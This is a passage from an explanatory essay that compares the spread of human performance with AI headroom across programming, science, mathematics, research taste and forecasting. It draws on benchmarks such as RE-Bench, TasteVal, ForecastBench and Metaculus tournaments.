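Programming contests avoid some of these problems. On Codeforces, a contest website, thousands of people work on the same problems for about two hours, and the site adjusts their ratings based on their finishing order. It uses the same formula as chess for the chance that one entrant finishes ahead of another. A newcomer is typically rated below 1200 and a grandmaster at least 2400. In 2024 Gennady Korotkevich became the first person to pass 4000. The range from 1200 to 4000 covers 2800 points, compared with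 2082 between a chess beginner and the human record, though points from two separate pools are not really comparable.

Because people enter many contests, their good and bad days tend to average out, which few laboratory experiments allow. But the ratings depend only on the order in which people finish. Someone who beats a rival by a minute gains as much as someone who solves three more problems, as long as they finish in the same place. Nobody can do better than solve every problem, so a perfect score, like winning every game in a chess match, doesn't show how much better the winner is.

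Contest skill is also a narrow part of what employers pay for. The organisers specify each problem completely, there is no existing code to understand, and automatic tests show at once whether the answer is right. Entrants can throw their programs away afterwards. A programmer at work often has to find out what the customer wants, change a large system that other people wrote, and keep it running for years.

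### Tasks without a human top mark

Headroom is easier to study when a task has a score that can keep rising. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs "heuristic" contests on problems, such as route planning, that are too large for anyone to find the best possible answer in the time available. A program scores each answer on how good it is. In July 2025, an OpenAI program came second in AtCoder's ten-hour world final. The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5% more. That December, an agent built by the company Sakana AI won one of the site's regular four-hour contests.

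These results compare machines with people, but they don't show how far either is from the best possible result. For some problems, researchers can calculate a limit that no answer can beat. If the best known delivery route is 103 km long and a calculation proves that every route must be at least 100 km, the headroom is at most 3 km, however much the contestants' routes differ.

Hardware also limits how fast a program can run. In 2020 Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two large tables of numbers with a simple Python program, which took about seven hours. They then rewrote it in a faster language, divided the work among the processor's cores and arranged the data to suit its memory. The final version took 0.41 seconds, which is over 60,000 times faster. It reached about 40% of the processor's theoretical maximum speed, so it could run at most 2.5 times faster on the same machine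 unless someone found a way to do less arithmetic.

RE-Bench is one of the few coding tests with both human scores and an estimate of the ceiling. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and consists of seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster or training a better model. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, but it is possible to score higher. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, give these figures for five of the tasks:

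| RE-Bench result | Score |
|---|---|
| Median human expert after 2 hours | 0.12 |
| Median human expert after 8 hours | 0.66 |
| Human attempts, 90th percentile | about 1.22 |
| Best human, on average across tasks | about 1.5 |
| Estimated ceiling | about 1.67 |

On this scale, the spread from the median expert at 8 hours to the best is 0.84, and the headroom above the best is 0.17, a fifth as much. The headroom is far less certain than the spread because the ceiling is an average of people's estimates for each task. Lifland and Jurkovic used an upper limit of about 2.0 when they forecast AI scores, which would triple the headroom to 0.5. The scores also can't be compared as ratios, because the starting code is set to zero.

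AI systems have since largely saturated this test. In 2024, an AI agent beat every human expert on one RE-Bench task, which was to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* converts METR's later results on all seven tasks into passes and fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passed 62% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, passed 97%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger set of tasks that METR uses to test models as nearly saturated. Passes and fails don't show whether Opus 4.6 was at the level of a good expert or close to the ceiling, because they leave out the scores that made RE-Bench useful for measuring headroom.

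### From more code to more software

AI tools now write much of the code that people used to write, so researchers can observe what happens when one part of a programmer's work becomes much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main program.

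The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. An active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. He et al. compared developers who adopted AI tools with their colleagues in the same month and estimated a 1.46-fold increase. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out any benefit from AI that reached everyone at once.

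The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. This is only weak evidence against a sudden fall in quality, because bad code can stay in place for a long time before anyone removes it.

The extra code still had to be reviewed, and the company's chosen measure of productivity did not capture how review changed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

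The gains were also uneven. Developers in the top quarter by AI use roughly tripled their pull requests, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy users may have been people whose output was rising anyway, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, the spread in pull requests can widen quickly without any change in how well people program on their own.

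Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work through more stages, using data on over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all the tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

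| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI and later human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single human stage and equal weights, output depends on the amount of code c and the amount of human work h:

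output = (½ × c^(−3) + ½ × h^(−3))^(−1/3)

If both are 1, output is 1. If c rises to 3 and h stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26.

The same arithmetic applies to the differences between programmers measured since 1968. Most of those experiments timed people writing or debugging a small program that someone else had specified. By this formula, a programmer three times as fast as a colleague at that stage and equal at everything else would produce about a quarter more finished software. Fast coders are probably better than average at design and review too, so their real advantage may be larger. But neither a speed ratio nor an estimate of headroom from one stage can be applied to the whole job. A machine that writes code a thousand times faster than the best person shows that there is great headroom in writing code, but perhaps very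 little in producing software until the machine can also do the other stages.

After software is released, people still have to find it and use it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of them found almost no users. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data don't show which. If the apps were poor, more skilled programming could help, but if people have little time to try new software, even perfect code would not increase its use much.

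## Scientists: unequal output, its causes and what AI has added

Scientists leave a public record of papers, patents, grants and citations, so researchers can compare whole professions instead of timing a few volunteers. These counts are usually more unequal than programmers' working times. But they also depend on luck, money and reputation, and people disagree about how much of the inequality comes from ability.

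### Counting papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of 6,891 chemists, taken from ten years of an index of chemistry papers, and of 1,325 physicists, taken from a history of physics. The number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of papers:

authors with n papers = authors with one paper / n²

For every 100 people with one paper, this gives 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, 61% of authors write just one, and the 6% who write ten or more produce about 45% of all papers.

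Lotka's sources listed only people who had published something. In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, studied the professional staff of large laboratories, including those who had published nothing. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case from this work, in which more than a third of the staff had no papers in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a major part of the total.

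As with the Putnam competition, the ratio between the best person and someone with a count of zero is undefined. Even the ratio to the average depends on who counts as a scientist. If a third of the staff publish nothing, leaving them out raises the average by half, and someone who had 15 times the average then has 10 times.

*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* says that papers and patents followed a lognormal distribution, as programmers' working times do. The best researchers produced at least ten times the average but earned only 50% to 100% more. Shockley concluded that a laboratory gets more for its money by hiring the most productive people, even at much higher salaries.

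### Eight steps to a paper

Shockley's best-known explanation for this inequality is that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The scientist must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make good use of criticism, actually submit the paper, and persist with any changes the journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, then

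output = number of attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every step produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times as much.

| Advantage at each of the eight steps | Output compared with the colleague |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 4.3 times |
| 50% | 26 times |
| 100% | 256 times |

By this formula, a machine that was only 10% better than the best human at each step would produce twice as many papers from the same number of attempts. A test of any single step might barely show that 10% advantage.

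One weak step can cancel this advantage. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at seven of the eight steps and equal at the eighth produces 17 times as much. If they are only a tenth as good as the colleague at the eighth, they produce 1.7 times as much, and if they are 6% as good, the advantage is gone. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of a review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, describes a similar model called o-ring production, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

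Current AI systems may well have weak steps of this kind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Several readers of the Shockley essay pointed out that a scientist can make up for a weak step by finding a good collaborator. An AI system can do the same by working with a person, though the person's time may then limit how much they produce together.

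The figure of 26 also depends on how many steps are counted, which is partly subjective. One reader noted that "ability to work on it" includes getting funding, designing an experiment and analysing the data. The same 50% advantage gives 5 times the output with four steps and 130 times with twelve.

How many people reach this output also depends on whether the eight abilities go together. Suppose that, at each step, being 50% better than the median is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If the abilities are unrelated, only about one person in 430 produces at least 26 times the median through any mix of strengths. If people who are good at one step are equally good at all the others, about one in six does.

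Shockley's formula treats each step as a chance of failure, but steps also take time. If each of eight steps takes a week, someone who is 50% faster at all of them finishes in 5.3 weeks and produces only 1.5 times as much. Someone who did seven steps instantly but still needed a week for the eighth would produce eight times as much. Real research involves both failure and delay, so a small advantage at every step probably multiplies output by less than the formula predicts.

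The chance of clearing a hurdle also can't exceed 100%. If an average scientist clears each hurdle half the time, one attempt in 256 becomes a paper. A scientist who clears each hurdle 75% of the time publishes one attempt in ten, which is the 26-fold advantage again. A perfect performer would publish every attempt, or ten times that scientist's output. But if the best scientists already clear each hurdle 90% of the time, perfection would only multiply their output by 2.3. Most of the headroom would then have to come from more attempts or more important problems. The formula counts papers, so choosing better problems raises its result only if that leads to more papers.

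### The argument over stars

Lotka's law is a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies output by the same factor. Under his formula, a one-in-a-thousand author has written about ten times as many papers as a one-in-a-hundred author, and a one-in-ten-thousand author about ten times as many again. In a lognormal distribution, the factor shrinks with each step. If the SD of the logarithms is 1, it is 2.1 for the first of these steps and 1.9 for the second. The two curves therefore give very different estimates of what a person slightly better than the best on record could do, even if both fit most scientists equally well.

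In 2012 the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued that power laws describe individual performance in general. They studied 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law fitted better than a bell curve in 94% of the samples. Spain and colleagues disputed the conclusion. Beck, Beatty and Sackett objected in 2014 that the measures themselves produced much of the inequality. For example, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted researchers' papers in leading journals, which left out anyone who had published only elsewhere. The comparison with a bell curve is also a weak test of a power law, since a lognormal distribution would often fit better than a bell curve too.

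Aguinis (2015) later studied when and why some kinds of work have fewer stars than others. 80,000 Hours lists conditions that make stars more likely, including complex and independent work, output with no ceiling, and markets where the winner takes most of the reward. Science meets most of these conditions. In many ordinary jobs, the top 1% of workers produce only 3% to 4% of total output, and the top 10% produce about a quarter.

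Knowing that a distribution is lognormal doesn't settle how unequal it is. The answer depends on the SD of the logarithms:

| SD of the logarithms | Share of output from the top 10% | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 3.4% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 20% |

The ordinary jobs resemble the second row, and so do the programmers in Jørgensen's data, whose lasting differences had an SD of 0.47. Daniel and Todd think reporting the top performers' share is more useful than arguing about the type of curve, because the data often can't tell a lognormal from a power law.

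*On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) compared how well three curves fitted the grant totals of 1,323 computer scientists funded by the US National Science Foundation and 524 biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health. A lognormal curve fitted the top 80% of both groups well, and a power law fitted both badly. The third curve, with a thinner tail, did not fit the biologists and only just fitted the computer scientists. The highest total was about 10 times the median among the computer scientists and 13 times among the biologists.

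The same method picked the lognormal for fighter pilots' victories and Olympic medals, so the result is less likely to be specific to how science is funded. But the tail became thinner when selection became less strict or resources temporarily doubled, although the people competing were presumably much the same. The lognormal may be a sign that skill had a fair chance to accumulate, as Zhukov and colleagues suggest, but many processes that multiply small advantages produce one, including some in which the advantages have nothing to do with skill.

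### Ability, luck and a head start

Lottery winnings are also very unequal, although every ticket has the same chance of winning. Daniel and Todd therefore separate differences in output that we can measure afterwards from differences that we could have predicted. The predictable differences matter more for estimating what a more able mind could do, and they can be much smaller.

Suppose that scientists' output over ten years is lognormal with an SD of 1, and that half of the variance is luck. A scientist at the 99th percentile produced about 10 times as much as the median scientist, but was probably also lucky. The best guess for their lasting advantage is about 3.2 times the median, and we should expect the same ratio over the next ten years.

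Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate the two parts in 2016, mainly with the careers of 2,887 physicists. In their model, the number of citations that a paper receives is

citations = Q × p

where Q is a constant for each scientist and p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating Q:

Q = e^(average log citations − average log luck)

If a scientist's three papers have 5, 20 and 80 citations, the geometric mean is 20. If typical luck in the field is worth 10 citations, the scientist's Q is 20 divided by 10, or 2.

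Luck has a large effect on a scientist's best paper. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that each work in a career is equally likely to have the most impact, in line with earlier results for scientists. People who write more papers have more chances to get lucky, so their best one tends to be better. If luck has an SD of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the best of 100 papers typically gets 2.6 times as many citations as the best of 10 by a scientist with the same Q.

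Luck alone doesn't fit the data, though, because some scientists repeatedly produce highly cited papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* also found that the Q model predicted people's greatest successes much better than a model without personal differences. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the Q model explains why scientists differ from each other but misses periods of unusual success within a single career.

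Even a constant Q need not measure ability. Lasting advantages, such as a famous employer, a large field or well-known co-authors, also raise it. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which scientists copy citations from each other could produce the same pattern, although the simplest version conflicts with Sinatra's findings and has to be adjusted to fit them. The paper draws on earlier studies of misprints in reference lists, which suggested that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers.

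This rival explanation is called *cumulative advantage*, or the Matthew effect. Early success brings attention and money, which bring more success. In a simple model, two equally able scientists start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to the citations they already have. After many citations, every possible split is equally likely. In half of such pairs, one scientist ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other, and in 18%, at least ten times as many.

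Cumulative advantage can't easily explain differences that show up before a career begins. 80,000 Hours reports that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict how much people later publish. High scorers may also get into better universities, so this doesn't rule out a head start, but the scores measure something about the person. Daniel and Todd guess that predictable differences are heavy-tailed in some fields, though usually less so than past results suggest. The evidence is clearest in science. Their guess seems right, so a tenfold gap in citations very likely overstates the gap in ability and is a poor basis for estimating what an even more able scientist could produce.

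### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

In November 2026, AI solved several mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer. These results are direct evidence of headroom because they go beyond what any human had achieved.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the announcement of a proof obtained with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

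The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a many-sided shape in many dimensions are connected by a path of edges whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof found by AI, which also passed the Lean checker, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that month.

The third problem was to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network, known as a minimum spanning tree. A day earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the number of links. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to check, simplify and clarify those ideas.

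For spanning trees, the limit on speed is known. Any method has to look at every link at least once, so none can beat linear time by more than a constant factor. Bernard Chazelle's method from 2000 was already within a factor of less than five of that limit for any network that could exist in practice. The AI result closed a gap that had been open for decades, but there was very little headroom left in running time.

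The other two problems lack even that scale, since a conjecture is either settled or not. As with a clean sweep in chess, success shows that the machine passed the human level but not by how much. A problem's age doesn't measure that margin either. People had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but nobody knows whether they would have needed another 5 or 500.

Solved problems also attract more attention than failed attempts. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports a June 2026 test in which the best model correctly answered six or seven questions from a fixed set of ten at research level. This gives a success rate, but not a ratio of the model's performance to a human mathematician's.

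All three open problems tested only part of Shockley's list. People had already chosen the problems and knew a solution would be worth having, and a proof can be checked step by step. An AI that solves problems brilliantly may still be poor at choosing them.

### Research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. AI systems do best on the parts that have a measurable goal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

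*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a ratio between machine and human performance, which the open problems do not. It has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the baseline needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

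The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So it probably used experiments more efficiently than these experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best of a few attempts per task is a strong baseline, but not the best any human could do.

The models still had some weaknesses. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks may not have called for one.

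TasteVal also gave everyone the problem to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge research before anyone has done it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model must pick the one in each pair that a researcher preferred.

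Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that they had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only such judgments, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answer for these pairs 77% of the time.

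The best model in August 2026, Fable 5, got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, or 60%. Guessing would get 46 right on average, give or take 5. All the other models were within the range of chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. In the same month, other AI systems were settling problems that no mathematician had been able to solve.

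The gap between 60% and 77% may overstate the difference in judgment. The people whose answers set the standard had discussed them with a colleague, while the models answered alone. The models also tended to favour whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. The online post *TASTE* reports that Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Much of its shortfall may therefore come from this tendency, which better training could presumably remove.

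The test also can't show whether a model judges research better than people do, because it counts every disagreement with the researchers as an error. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limit. It compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, with what scientists published in 2026, so a proposal better than anything people tried that year would have counted as a miss. The models matched the broad directions of human work but were far behind on concrete approaches.

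## Tasks limited by chance or by our ability to judge

When a machine reaches the level of the best people and seems to stop there, the task may have no headroom left, or the test may be unable to register anything better. Chance can leave no room for improvement, as in calling a coin toss. If people grade the answers, they may miss remaining headroom because they mark down answers better than their own.

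### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that most tasks leave little room above trained people. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. The part about headroom has four premises:

1. People's most notable limitation is speed, which is why machines far outperform them at chess.
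2. Most real tasks don't need fast reactions or long calculations at high speed. Where one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge.
3. Many other tasks have a high *irreducible error*, which is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor with the available information.
4. Trained people are already close to that limit.

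Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that it will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They leave open how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen).

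Chess fits the first premise, since much of an engine's lead depends on how long its opponent has to think. Mathematics fits the argument less well, because in 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Lack of time can hardly have been the mathematicians' only limitation.

### What chance does to a forecaster's score

The *Brier score* is a standard measure of forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero.

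Suppose that an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, and no other forecast has a better one. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q,

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. Researchers also call this kind of limit a *noise ceiling*, although here it is a floor because lower scores are better.

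| Forecast, when the true chance is 70% | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% is off by ten percentage points, yet could improve their score by less than 5%. Small differences like this are also hard to detect because luck can decide short contests, as in poker. After 100 separate questions of this kind, a forecaster who always says 60% still has about a 12% chance of being ahead of one who always says 70%. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 questions.

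### Better information lowers the floor

The "true chance" of 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 70% is the best estimate for anyone who has read only the national polls, but local polls would raise that estimate to 90% in half of such races and lower it to 50% in the other half. Someone who has read both can expect a score of 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 on average. Someone who knew every result in advance would score zero.

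The floor on forecasting error falls as news arrives. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses data from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, to compare two prediction-market prices for each of 3,175 resolved questions. The price ten days before forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.084, and the price on the due date had a score of 0.077. Ten days of news therefore removed about 9% of the error.

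So the fourth premise holds only if people already use nearly all the information that could help them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, doubts that they do. De Neufville thinks people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. Preseen's program has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If this kind of research improves forecasts, speed matters in forecasting, contrary to the second premise.

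On some questions there may be little useful information left to find. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. Its author had helped study forecasts of American football, baseball and film revenues, in which prediction markets did only slightly better than polls or very simple statistical models. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis with a similar result for the 2026 US midterm elections. The markets did no better than forecasts based mainly on polls for most of the race, though they pulled ahead near election day as the polls became outdated. When such different methods do about equally well, they may all be close to what public information allows. They may also all be missing the same facts, so their similar accuracy is weak evidence of a limit.

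### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the most direct test of the first prediction. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI programs, or bots, answered 297 questions about the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot a place. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

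The table adds the summer result from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
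| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.3 means about 0.3% lower.

The bots went from losing heavily to nearly matching the human forecasters in about a year. The 95% interval for the spring score is −4.9 to 2.4, which rules out another gap like those of 2025, though either side could have a small lead. The change between spring and summer is too small to show whether the bots are still gaining.

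The best individuals are still human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In spring, the top bot scored −4.5 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The samples are small, but if the difference is real, the top bot had not reached the limit set by the bots' combined information, because adding weaker bots could not have improved on a score at that limit.

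These questions covered business, sport and science as well as geopolitics, so they test a broader skill than the one Narayanan and Kapoor named. As in their prediction, AI competed against a team of trained people, who could use their own tools. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the professionals' strength may come from AI.

### Superforecasters and market prices

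ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the other half from regularly updated data such as share prices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

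Dominus compared these scores with those from using the market price as the forecast. The table shows each forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative number means a better forecast than the market's.

| Forecast on market questions | Difference from the market's score |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.022 |
| Median of the superforecasters | −0.017 |
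| The price from ten days earlier, copied unchanged | +0.008 |

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is about 0.005, half the penalty added by forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70%. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were clearly worse than the market price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market, which suggests that the market's error is not the lowest possible.

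The comparison with people is shaky, though. Thirty-nine superforecasters made a single set of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have known outcomes so far. The AI systems answered other questions later, so the ranking depends on a statistical correction for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, which they mostly could not do here. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but these objections are sound. One participant notes in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

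Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations cited market-based trackers. But Dominus points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw market prices, and some used them in their reasoning.

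The questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus were about future events, but some earlier claims of parity relied on past events, whose outcomes can leak into an AI's training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and their test on future events covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

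Narayanan and Kapoor's own example was elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. Assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was undecided, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket had 0.101. With a Republican win there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

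About two fifths of that 0.015 lead comes from one close race in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, Polymarket gave 43%, and the Democrat won. If the Republican had won, the lead would have been about 0.004. Good Judgment did not include an AI system in the comparison, but an AI's lead or deficit over so few races could change just as easily with one result.

### Whether parity supports the argument

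The prediction about forecasting has held so far, since no AI system has clearly outperformed the best trained people. In December 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AIs would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The summer tournament doesn't show that. The top bot ranked above six of the ten professionals, but it was the luckiest or best of 274 bots, and the two teams were level.

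However, we would also see parity if AI were still improving and happened to be passing the human level now. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander therefore treats forecasting as a test case for the whole argument. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. But we should expect AI to far surpass humans in other skills if it does so in forecasting. Alexander thinks the answer should be clear by about mid-2028.

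*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* disputes this reasoning. Its author agrees that forecasting is close to its limit and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at it, but thinks most other tasks have far more room for improvement. In that case, judging AI by forecasting would be like judging it by a children's board game that involves no skill. This objection seems right. AI might become only slightly superhuman at forecasting because some error is irreducible, which would tell us little about programming or medicine, where errors have different causes.

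Averaging the professionals' and the bots' forecasts would be a more direct test than waiting. Two teams at the limit for the same information should give the same probabilities, so their average can't be better than either forecast. If the average is clearly better than either, at least one team still has headroom.

### Persuasion at a cost

Narayanan and Kapoor limited their second prediction to persuading people against their own interest, because people lose nothing by telling a researcher they have changed their minds. They discuss the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of these only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others asked people to make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. The tests therefore don't show whether an AI could talk someone into doing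 something dangerous.

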